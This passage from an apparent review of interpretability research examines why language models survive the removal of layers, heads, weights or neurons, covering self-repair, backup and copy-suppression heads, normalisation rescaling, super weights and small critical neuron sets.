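Here Fⱼ is the update from layer j, gⱼ is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest at that point), and the sum runs over the remaining layers. A layer improves the prediction when its update points against the gradient, which makes its term negative. Deleting that layer mainly removes its own term from the sum. In every layer of Pythia 6.9B, the update pointed at least slightly against the gradient at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak, with a cosine never larger than 0.05 in magnitude, but far stronger than chance would give in a space of over eight million dimensions. The approximation leaves out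 interactions between layers, so it cannot show that they are small.

### Which depths are fragile

Damage to the first layer was already known to be especially harmful in networks without skip connections. In AlexNet, Cheney and colleagues could delete over 70% of the weights in any layer after the second and lose less than 30% of the network's performance. The same damage to the first layer reduced performance almost to chance, which is 0.5% for five guesses among 1,000 classes. Deleting half of the weights in the second layer left accuracy at 60.7%, between the results for the first layer and for later ones. The first layer was even more sensitive to the loss of whole filters, and removing half of them reduced performance by over 95%.

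Cheney and colleagues suggest that later layers tolerate damage better because they receive many overlapping features and can manage without some of them, while the first layer receives only pixels. The first layer's filters also seem to depend on one another, since removing one from an almost complete set did more harm than removing one from a depleted set. Early damage may also do more harm because it passes through more layers and has more chances to grow. Cheney and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because the harm would then keep shrinking with the depth of the damaged layer, but it levelled off from the third layer onwards.

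In a transformer, the first layer helps turn tokens into usable lists of numbers, and Lad and colleagues regard it as an extension of that step. Without it, every later layer receives input unlike any it received in training. The parallel with AlexNet is weaker for the middle layers, because scattered damage leaves some of a layer's features intact, and a network can survive that without skip connections. When Cheney and colleagues added random noise to the weights of VGG-16, with the same spread as each layer's own weights, performance fell by no more than about 5% for most of the upper layers. The VGG network that Veit and colleagues tested, however, could not survive the loss of any complete layer.

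### Duplicated work, small updates and dropout

A middle layer might be removable because its neighbours do the same work. Lad and colleagues tested this in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL by comparing each block's output before and after a swap. In part of the first half of the network, the output of an MLP block moved one place earlier was closer to the usual output of the block it replaced than to its own. This suggests that neighbouring blocks there can partly stand in for each other. In the second half, an MLP block's output changed little when the block moved, and it had little in common with its neighbours' outputs. Those blocks seem to tolerate reordering because they do separate jobs that need no particular order. Duplication therefore fits the first half better than the second. Self-repair in later layers could also be mistaken for duplication.

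Late layers may also be removable because they change the stream very little. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared the size of each layer's update with the size of the stream in Meta's 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. One cause is that the stream grows as layers add to it, while each layer first rescales its input to a standard size. A late layer would therefore need larger weights to have the same relative effect, and weight decay, a common training rule, penalises large weights.

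This explanation also has limits. The drop comes near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, whereas in Pythia 6.9B every layer after the first could be removed. Small updates can still matter a great deal. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a late layer affected next-token prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one.

The third possible explanation is dropout, a training method that switches off random activations so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, and Lad and colleagues suspect that this is partly why it withstood layer deletion better than Pythia. But GPT-2's layers are also smaller, so deleting one removes less of the model's computation. Dividing total parameters by the number of layers gives about 31 million per layer for GPT-2 XL and 58 million for Pythia 1.4B. Two of AlexNet's fully connected layers were also trained with dropout,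 and when Cheney and colleagues deleted up to 80% of their weights, performance fell by less than 5%. But these layers come late in the network and are by far the largest, which could also explain why the damage had so little effect.

A network can survive losing a layer even if it was trained without dropout. Veit and colleagues trained their main residual network without randomly removing blocks. When they trained another with stochastic depth, which skips whole blocks at random during training, it was only slightly more resilient, mostly at the blocks that shrink the image. Skip connections seem to matter most, combined with layers whose updates are small or don't depend closely on neighbouring layers, and dropout probably adds a little.

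### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues connect the depth pattern to what the layers do by proposing that a language model works in four stages. They support this with measurements on sixteen models, including some from the Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, the NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper, calls the scheme a hypothesis.

In the first stage, detokenization, the model joins tokens into words and names. Early attention heads give an unusually large share of their attention to the previous five tokens, as joining tokens would require. The second stage, feature engineering, builds up information about meaning. Lad and colleagues support this with simple classifiers, trained on the activations to tell whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The classifiers' accuracy rose with depth until about the middle of the network and then fell.

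The third stage, prediction ensembling, turns this information into candidate next tokens. From about the midpoint, the models have more neurons that raise the probability of particular groups of tokens. If many of these neurons raise the probability of the same token, removing one layer should change the prediction little. In the last stage, neurons that lower probabilities come to outnumber those that raise them, and the prediction becomes more certain. Lad and colleagues call this stage residual sharpening in the 2024 paper and residual calibration in the NeurIPS version. They tested it by running blocks of five layers twice. Repeating layers from the second half made the final prediction more certain than in the intact model, while repeating earlier layers increased certainty less.

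Part of the evidence for a change near the midpoint comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to the stream after an intermediate layer to get the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. Under the logit lens, the first half of the network seems to make little progress towards the final answer. But Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens is unreliable, because early layers can represent the same information in a different form. In some models, its top prediction was often the input token. Their tuned lens first applies a learned translation to each layer's stream, and its predictions had lower perplexity and tended to approach the final one smoothly. The boundary between the second and third stages may therefore be less sharp than it appears with the logit lens. Lad and colleagues also say that the stages overlap and describe averages,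 so individual tokens may not follow them.

A translation fitted to one layer also usually worked on nearby layers, with only a modest rise in perplexity. So neighbouring layers seem to use similar representations, which would help a layer work when the one before it is missing.

### Do deep layers do new work?

If late layers mostly polish a prediction, a deeper model may be repeating a shallower model's work in smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, using ten grade-school mathematics problems. They chose mathematics because solving a problem in steps should require later layers to build on the results of earlier ones, and because layer removal is known to harm it most. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the update of each later layer changed:

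relative change = ‖u − u′‖ / ‖u‖

Here u is the later layer's normal update, u′ is its update after the skip, and the bars denote a vector's length. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates strongly, and skipping one in the second half changed them much less. In a variant of the experiment, the researchers skipped the layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect only at later ones. Layers in the second half then had hardly any influence, apart from a few at the very top. So layers in the second half seem to refine the current prediction, largely independently of each other, without computing results that later tokens use.

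Csordás and colleagues found that the models did not use deeper layers for harder problems. The average depth of the layers that influenced later tokens, weighted by their influence, did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. They also fitted linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, as they would be if the larger model were a stretched-out version of the smaller one.

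The larger model may still do new work, because a linear map can match layers well and still fail to predict some computations. The extra layers are also useful. Across 132 open models, deeper ones generally scored better, even after a statistical correction for other differences in scale. The small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps of a calculation, so general language models may use depth poorly because of how developers train them.

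The pattern also appears in models that learn from protein sequences instead of human language. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) ran the same kind of layer-skipping test on these models. Skipping early layers usually changed later layers more than skipping late layers did. In the 15-billion-parameter version of the protein model ESM2, skipping many of the layers in the second half had little effect on the layers after them.

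*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) attributes the weakness of deep layers to growth in the variance, or spread, of the stream's values. In the common transformer design that rescales the input to each block, this variance can grow exponentially with depth, so that deep layers tend to pass on their input almost unchanged. In the paper's training experiments, several forms of sparsity, in which parts of the computation are zero or inactive, were associated with slower variance growth and better use of the layers, though other differences between the models might contribute to this association. If the explanation is right, removing a middle layer could do more harm to a model that uses its depth better.

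## How later parts compensate for a removed part

In self-repair, later parts of a network offset some of the damage from an ablation. This happens without retraining or any other change to the weights, and it lasts only as long as the ablation.

A network can also survive damage without any repair. Suppose the correct next token scores 5 points higher than the next-highest token, and one attention head contributes 2 of those points. If an experimenter removes the head and nothing else changes, the lead falls to 3 and the model still gives the right answer. This is redundancy, in which the other parts already contributed enough before the removal. In self-repair, a later part changes its output after the removal, so the lead falls by less than 2. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so the experimenter has to compare scores to tell them apart.

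Biologists use a related term, degeneracy, which Edelman and Gally discussed in 2001. It means that different kinds of parts can do the same job, as when several triplets of DNA letters code for the same amino acid. In a transformer, an attention head and an MLP neuron that can both raise the probability of the same name would be an example. Degeneracy includes both redundancy, where both parts are always active, and self-repair, where one part does the job only after the other is removed.

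### Measuring repair

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair by comparing the total effect of removing a head with the head's direct effect. It measures both effects on the correct token's logit (the number the model converts into a probability) minus the average logit of all tokens.

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the score after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct contribution to it. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the score and its replacement adds nothing, so ΔDE is −2.0. If the score falls by only 0.6, self-repair is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4, and later parts have made up 70% of the loss. If the score falls by 3.0, self-repair is −1.0. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage, since later parts evidently work worse without the head's output.

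The formula gives a net figure, so a repair of 1.4 could be 2.0 points of compensation minus 0.6 points of breakage. It counts only what a head adds to the score directly. Some heads mainly prepare information for later heads, and the formula cannot show whether another part has prepared that information instead. It also does not cover recovery over several words of generated text.

### The Hydra effect

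*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found strong compensation in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The researchers gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They expected the total effect of each replacement to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, because the replacement should also disrupt later layers that use the layer's output. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect.

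To find out why, McGrath and colleagues compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised its contribution to the model's leading token, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many late MLP layers, which lower the leading token's score in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. The researchers named the increase in the other attention layer's contribution after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when Hercules cut one off. They acknowledge that the model usually still ends up worse off.

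In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Attention layers contributed more after early ablations, whereas late MLP layers provided almost all of the compensation when attention layer 23 was ablated. The compensation for that layer was also nearly proportional to the size of its direct effect, which accounted for 92% of the variance in the response across prompts. Ablating early layers had large total effects, but these layers have almost no direct effect, so the comparison provides little information about them.

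### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a large change, and factual prompts cover only a narrow sample of what a model does. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated attention heads one at a time in Pythia-1B, over a million tokens of its training text. For many heads, mostly in later layers, the score fell by less than the head's direct effect. They found the same in other models, including GPT-2 and Llama 7B. Later parts usually made up for only some of the lost effect.

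Repair varies a lot around these averages. Two heads in Pythia-410M seemed well repaired on average, but on individual tokens the repair ranged from very little to more than the head had contributed, so that removing the head sometimes raised the score. Another head in the same model had large direct effects with no clear relation to the change in the score. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

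Repair can make circuits harder to identify. Rushing and Nanda are fairly unconcerned about the most important heads, since a few heads matter far more than the rest and their effects will stand out even when partly hidden. Heads near the borderline are more of a problem, because different amounts of repair could cause them to be wrongly included or left out.

### Three routes to the same result

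In the invented case, removing a head that adds 2.0 points costs only 0.6. At least three different arrangements could produce this.

| | Removed head | Responding part | All other parts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup: intact | 2.0 | 0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| Backup: head removed | 0 | 1.4 | 14.0 | 15.4 |
| Counterweight: intact | 2.0 | −1.4 | 15.4 | 16.0 |
| Counterweight: head removed | 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
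| Rescaling: intact | 2.0 | – | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| Rescaling: head removed | 0 | – | 15.4 | 15.4 |

Self-repair is 1.4 in all three cases, but only the backup starts doing something new. The counterweight already opposes the head in the intact network and stops when the head is removed. With rescaling, no part changes its output.

Rescaling comes from layer normalisation. Before a transformer computes its scores, it divides the final residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. A head that helps to predict a token often pushes the stream in the same direction as other parts do, so removing it makes the stream shorter. S then falls to a smaller value S′, and every remaining contribution counts for more. If nothing else responds, the change in the score is

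Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

The table uses a ratio S/S′ of 1.1, which gives 0.1 · 16 + 1.1 · (−2.0) = −0.6. Real ratios tend to be smaller, but Rushing and Nanda point out that even a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 points to a 10-point gap between two tokens.

Rushing and Nanda could isolate this rescaling effect in the last layer of Pythia-160M because Pythia runs each layer's attention and MLP blocks in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a last-layer head. For one such head, they examined the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the intact head also raised that score. Across several models, rescaling offset about 30% of a head's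 direct effect on average. This figure is rough because the researchers had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average.

They also found that individual MLP neurons can help compensate for a removed head. They ablated a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M and examined the tokens on which that layer repaired the most. The neuron responsible for the largest share of the repair had usually lowered the correct token's score in the intact model, and lowered it less after the ablation. In Llama 7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the final MLP layer offset at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neuron involved is not always the same. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that repaired the most on more than 16% of the tokens.

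Attention heads can also compensate for a removed part. GPT-2 small has a copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of whatever token the model is already predicting. When an ablation weakens that prediction, the head suppresses it less, which offsets some of the loss.

### Backup heads

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification. The circuit's name mover heads copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers who discovered the circuit ablated these heads, other heads that had contributed little began to copy the name instead. The researchers called these heads backup name movers.

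Rushing and Nanda note that the backup heads also copy names in the intact model, on other kinds of text, so they are not only a reserve for failures. They suggest that layers improve a guess at the next token, much as Greff and colleagues proposed for features in image classifiers, and call this the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, if an earlier part has written a signal that a name is needed, the first head able to supply one does so, and its output signals to later heads that the name is already there. If that head is removed, no name has been supplied when the signal reaches the next head that can respond.

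Two experiments by Rushing and Nanda fit this account. When they fed the backup heads the stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names. When they added a head's output to its own input in GPT-2 medium, the head's contribution shrank, and scaling up the added output shrank it further. However, they had the impression that some basic heads are not repaired, including induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

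*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) complicates this last point. Ablating the five strongest induction heads in each of several models removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain from induction, with the smallest loss in GPT-2 large. Something clearly made up for the missing heads in that model, but it may have been redundancy, since we cannot tell from a small loss whether the other heads changed what they were doing.

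### A repair mechanism or a by-product?

McGrath and colleagues describe language models as actively repairing themselves, and some of their evidence suggests a mechanism for this. The compensation is large, comes from particular later layers, and grows with the amount lost. But it is hard to explain why training would produce such a mechanism. As McGrath and colleagues point out, a model in normal use never loses a layer, so parameters devoted to repair would seem to be wasted.

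Dropout could explain self-repair, because it trains a network to cope with missing activations. The researchers who discovered the backup heads suspected that it was the cause in GPT-2. But the Chinchilla model also repairs itself, and it was trained without dropout or random layer skipping, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair. Dropout may still strengthen self-repair in GPT-2, and training might favour repair for another reason. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates might occasionally break a part, which would make it useful for the network to tolerate the loss.

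Compensation may instead be a side effect of things the network does anyway. This is plainly true of rescaling, since the normalisation happens on every run. Rushing and Nanda write that they first assumed the models were repairing themselves on purpose, and that rescaling made them more cautious. Their 30% figure for rescaling is low enough that other explanations remain possible.

A complete removal can't distinguish a backup from a counterweight, because both leave the same score. A partial one might. A part that switches on when another fails should stay flat while the damage is slight and then rise, whereas a counterweight should change steadily from the start. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether statements were true or false.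 In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons by degrees from their normal activation (λ = 1) to the one they had on a matching statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1). At each step they measured how much a later unit contributed to the verdict, and fitted a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

A negative γ means the unit supports the original verdict more as the main neurons' signal weakens. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ explained 65–91% of the variance in contributions at two other values, depending on the model. A slightly curved line fitted better, so the response is smooth but not exactly linear.

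Ahmad and colleagues then studied the name circuit in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten later heads followed the same pattern, among them five of the seven backup name movers, and all seven had negative slopes. The copy-suppression head had a slope of −0.89, more than twice the size of the other nine heads' slopes combined. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the apparent self-repair is the release of an opposition already present in the intact model.

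The experiments are good evidence against a reserve that stays idle until something fails, but weaker evidence that every compensating part is a counterweight. A negative slope would also appear if the main heads suppressed a backup head by varying amounts, as the iterative inference hypothesis implies. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out parts that have no link to the main signal in the intact model and activate only under ablation. They also chose the 81 units because their outputs favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion of negative slopes may differ in other units.

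They found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because swapping in an opposite signal need not shorten the stream as deletion does. The swapping approach may also explain some of the noise in earlier results. Replacing an activation with zero, an average or a random value moves it by a different amount on each prompt, relative to the difference that matters for that prompt, so the response of later parts also varies.

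Another experiment suggests that backup heads and copy-suppression heads respond to different things. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed the output of the main name-retrieving heads in Pythia models from the input of selected later heads, but left it in place for the rest of the network. The copy-suppression heads suppressed less, but the backup heads barely responded. Backup heads therefore seem to react to wider changes in the network and not simply to the missing output. On balance, a dedicated repair mechanism looks unlikely, although normalisation and counterweights do not fully explain the backup response.

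### Repair in larger models

Whether or not the compensation is a by-product, it protects the answer. Gupta and colleagues showed this by ablating name-retrieving heads while holding the backup heads at their normal outputs, so they could not compensate. The score in the table is the right name's lead over the wrong one, and the ablations lower it by a similar number of points in each Pythia model. A negative loss means the lead grew.

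| Parameters | Points removed | Loss of lead | Loss with backup heads held | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 32% |

After the ablation, the three smaller models recovered the whole loss, and the three larger ones recovered less than half of it. Preventing the backup heads from responding reduced performance at every model size. In the largest model, the other attention heads together added only 0.07 points after the ablation, yet keeping the backup heads from responding caused a further loss of 0.30 points. One possible reason is that changes in different heads partly cancel out.

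The mix of repair mechanisms also differs between models. In the smallest model, weaker copy suppression supplied 0.58 points of repair. In the 1-billion-parameter model it supplied none, and a single attention head accounted for at least 90% of the helpful response from other heads. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it took 34 heads to reach the same share. When Gupta and colleagues removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, 0.32 of the 0.97 points of repair came from weaker copy suppression, 0.51 from other heads and MLP layers, and about 0.14 from normalisation.

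The decline with size may occur partly because larger models have less suppression to release. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, copy-suppression heads remove about 1.1 points, a quarter of the final lead, compared with 0.2 points in the 12-billion-parameter model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models favour the right name too strongly in their middle layers and correct this later. The logit lens shows a middle-layer peak in the four smaller models but not in the two largest. Their explanation is tentative, because the peak disappears when the right name's score is compared with the average score of all other tokens instead of the wrong name's score.

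Later parts also compensate for damage milder than deletion. When Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of the name-retrieving heads to 4 bits, 55% of the lost contribution reached the output in the smallest Pythia model and 91% in the largest. In OPT, another family of open models, the share rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. A compression method that seems harmless in a small model might therefore do more damage in a large one.

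The decline in repair was found on one task with templated sentences, with a single training run for each model size, so it doesn't show that large models are more fragile in general. Lad and colleagues found that models with more layers usually kept more of their predictions after losing a layer, and GPT-2 large was least affected by losing its induction heads. The evidence on self-repair as a whole still comes from fairly small models. None in these experiments has more than 12 billion parameters, and the newest date from 2024.

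## Single weights and small groups of neurons that a model cannot lose

Setting a single weight to zero can make a language model with billions of weights write gibberish. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed this in Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, and called the weight a super weight. It lies in the MLP block of the third layer. Removing it raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211 and lowered average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1%, which is close to guessing. When the researchers kept the super weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the super weight, perplexity rose only to 6.08 and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

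Many models can lose a whole middle layer, so the number of missing weights evidently does not determine the damage. Most middle layers change the residual stream only slightly, whereas the super weight produces one of the largest numbers in the network, which every later layer receives. Llama-7B's super weight is in its third layer, so the model probably could not tolerate losing that layer.

### From one weight to a very large activation

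Llama's MLP block expands its input into a longer list x and multiplies this list by an output matrix W. The result is a list y, which the block adds to the stream. Each number in y is a sum:

y_j = Σ W_jk · x_k

Normally many terms contribute to each number in y. But in Llama-7B's third layer, the number at position 7,003 of x can be very large, and the weight connecting it to position 3,968 of y is also very large. Their product is so large that the other terms hardly matter. Earlier researchers had observed such numbers in the stream and named them massive activations. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that they can be up to 100,000 times the size of other activations.

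Skip connections carry the massive activation through the rest of the network at the same size and in the same position, whatever the prompt. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight, the activation shrank by 75%. This link lets them find super weights by running one prompt and looking for a layer in which both x and y contain a spike. The positions of the two spikes identify the weight. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, but Phi-3-mini had six.

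Removing the super weight shifts the model's predictions towards common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigns "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled and that of a comma rose about tenfold.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the massive activation accounts for all of this by removing the super weight and restoring the activation to its original value. Average accuracy rose to about 50%, recovering 42% of the loss, but perplexity was still 721. The super weight must also act in other ways, perhaps through its smaller effects on other tokens. The 42% may be too high, because on two of the seven tests the published accuracy after restoration equals the intact model's to two decimal places, which could be a copying error.

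### Attention to the first token

The massive activation usually appears on the first token, which also receives an unusually large share of attention in many language models. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A common explanation for attention sinks is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy puts most of its weight on a token that contributes little to its output. If attention to this token depends on its massive activation, losing the activation could disturb heads throughout the network.

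The evidence for this link conflicts. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that zeroing the first MLP block's contribution to the opening token in Llama 3 8B prevented attention sinks from forming at any depth. Yu and colleagues expected removing a super weight to have the same effect, but the sinks persisted while the model's performance collapsed. The sinks may have persisted because removing the super weight left a quarter of the activation in place. Some models, including Pythia 410M, also build up massive activations at more than one depth, so removing one source may leave another. Since a model can fail with its sinks intact, the loss of sinks cannot fully explain the failure.

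Massive activations may also arise in more than one way. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to the normalisation and weights of one layer, where they appear abruptly, and finds that their direction is stable from then on. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, found that massive activations are computed differently for the first token than for later ones.

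### A replication in ten models

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal in ten models. For five of them, they used weight positions from Yu and colleagues' work, and all five collapsed. Removing two weights from OLMo-1B, a small open research model, raised its perplexity from 13.1 to 47,951. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but it still answered 60.5% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 73.3% before the removal and about 25% for guessing. Evidently, a model can still rank four given answers fairly well when it can no longer predict ordinary text.

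In the other five models, the researchers zeroed the two largest weights in the MLP output matrices, and nothing measurable changed. They conclude that the collapse does not occur in all language models. But they also used a different method to choose the weights in these models, and Yu and colleagues had already found that the largest weights need not be the critical ones. The five models may have super weights that a search for activation spikes would find. The result does show that a weight's size alone is a poor guide to whether a model can lose it.

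Subramanian and colleagues also checked whether the spikes depend on the prompt. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 text samples they tried.

They then tested whether fine-tuning works well when it changes only such important weights. They trained between 100 and 8,192 of these weights in OLMo-1B and froze everything else. Accuracy on the science questions fell from 60.7% to between 25% and 26.3%, and training the neighbouring weights as well did not help. Training 4,096 random positions in the same matrices raised accuracy to 64.2%, though they ran this comparison only once.

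They suggest that changing a critical weight on its own breaks its relation to the frozen weights around it. However, Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so even the smallest trained group consisted mostly of other weights. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the researchers chose the trained positions by size or by activation spikes. The experiment therefore shows that training these groups fails, but not that the super weights are responsible.

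### Critical sets of neurons

A critical set is a very small group of weights or neurons whose joint removal destroys performance. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports a search for critical sets of neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It defines a neuron as one activation, identified by its layer and position. Most of the critical ones are outputs of an MLP block's output matrix. Masking such a neuron sets to zero what the block adds to one coordinate of the stream, including the contribution of any super weight that feeds this coordinate. (The MLP neurons that Rushing and Nanda studied lie one step earlier, before the output matrix.)

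The search has two stages. First, the researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent a short text, 100 times over, and rank every neuron s by how much its activation A changes on average:

importance(s) = average of | A_s(clean) − A_s(noisy) |

They then mask one more neuron at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, until perplexity on the text has risen at least tenfold. In most models this took between 3 and 13 neurons. In one 70-billion-parameter model, the same three neurons came up for 16 texts in five languages.

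Masking three neurons raised perplexity from 9.98 to 6.25 × 10²¹ in Gemma-7B and from 10.23 to about 22,400 in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The paper's abstract wrongly attributes the larger rise, described as up to 20 orders of magnitude, to a 72-billion-parameter model. The paper also gives the Qwen model over 1.1 billion neurons without explaining the count. Counting each coordinate of each component's output once would give a total in the millions, so the claim that three neurons in a billion are critical is unreliable.

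Spreading probability evenly over Gemma's vocabulary would give a perplexity of at most a few hundred thousand, so the damaged model must be giving almost all of its probability to wrong tokens. After losing seven neurons, Llama-3.3-70B answered every sample question with a string of backslashes. It and two other large models scored zero on seven benchmarks, including a four-option science test on which guessing would give 25%. The scoring required a coherent answer in a set format, so the zeros show that the models could no longer write one, but not whether they still favoured the right option.

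### A coupled circuit or four substitutes?

For two small models with four critical neurons each, the researchers masked every possible combination. The table gives the resulting perplexities.

| Neurons masked | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
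| All four | 1,590,000 | 387,000 |

Removing any one neuron alone does not cause the collapse. In the 1-billion-parameter model, removing all four together raises the logarithm of perplexity by 11.4, while the increases from removing each one separately add up to 0.09.

The four neurons seem much more redundant than tightly coupled. When three were masked in the smaller model, whichever one remained was enough to keep perplexity at 24.9 or below. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* instead interprets the result as a tightly coupled circuit, in which each neuron depends critically on input from the others. If that were so, masking any one neuron should have stopped the rest from working. The paper also says that the remaining neurons can partly compensate for a missing one, which fits redundancy better.

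Performance gets slightly worse with each neuron lost, and some neurons are better substitutes than others. In the 3-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 15.4 with one particular neuron left and 30.2 with another. A simple explanation would be that all four neurons add to the same quantity and the model works as long as the total stays above some level, but the experiment does not identify such a quantity. Nobody has published the same test for the critical sets of Gemma-7B or Qwen2.5-72B.

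### How much of the sudden collapse comes from the method

The paper calls the collapse a phase transition, a term from physics for an abrupt change at a threshold, such as water freezing. The search resembles targeted removal in network theory, which deletes the most important nodes first, but the search ranks neurons by their response to noise rather than by their connections.

The collapse looks abrupt partly because of the stopping rule. The search ends at the first group that raises perplexity tenfold, so every smaller group it tried must have raised it by less. Perplexity would also stay flat for a long stretch and then jump if a single neuron, ranked seventh, did all the harm. Only testing subsets of the group can rule this out.

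However, the rule does not determine the size of the final jump. In Llama-3.2-1B, masking the last of the four neurons multiplied perplexity by more than 60,000. Perplexity rose less in other models. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, it rose from 7.4 to 101 only after the researchers had masked 45 neurons. When they required a hundredfold rise instead, masking up to 1,000 neurons did not produce one.

Better evidence for a threshold comes from an experiment that multiplied the activations of all the critical neurons by the same factor. One of the two models tested was a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further for reasoning. The table shows both models' perplexities.

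| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 7.90 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |

Halving the activations did little harm, but reducing them to 30% of their original values ruined the models' performance. A stopping rule could not produce this pattern, so these two models do have a steep threshold. There are too few measurements to tell whether performance drops in a sudden jump or along a steep but smooth curve.

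### A lost function or a broken scale?

The collapse might mean that the critical neurons carry information that the model needs for language. Alternatively, they might only keep the numbers in later layers within the range that those layers had in training. The second explanation is plausible because of layer normalisation, which in Llama models divides every number in the stream by the root mean square of the list before each block:

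x̂ = x / √(mean of x²)

Suppose a token's stream has 4,096 numbers, all of size 1 except for one of 1,000. The root mean square is about 15.7, so normalization shrinks the other numbers to about 0.064. If an ablation reduces the large number to 1, the root mean square becomes 1 and the other numbers stay at 1. The next block receives those other numbers at about 16 times their previous size, although the ablation changed only one number.

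*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* argues against a numerical cause because the collapse was almost identical in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, with no overflow. This rules out rounding errors but not a broken scale, since the rescaling in the example would occur even in exact arithmetic.

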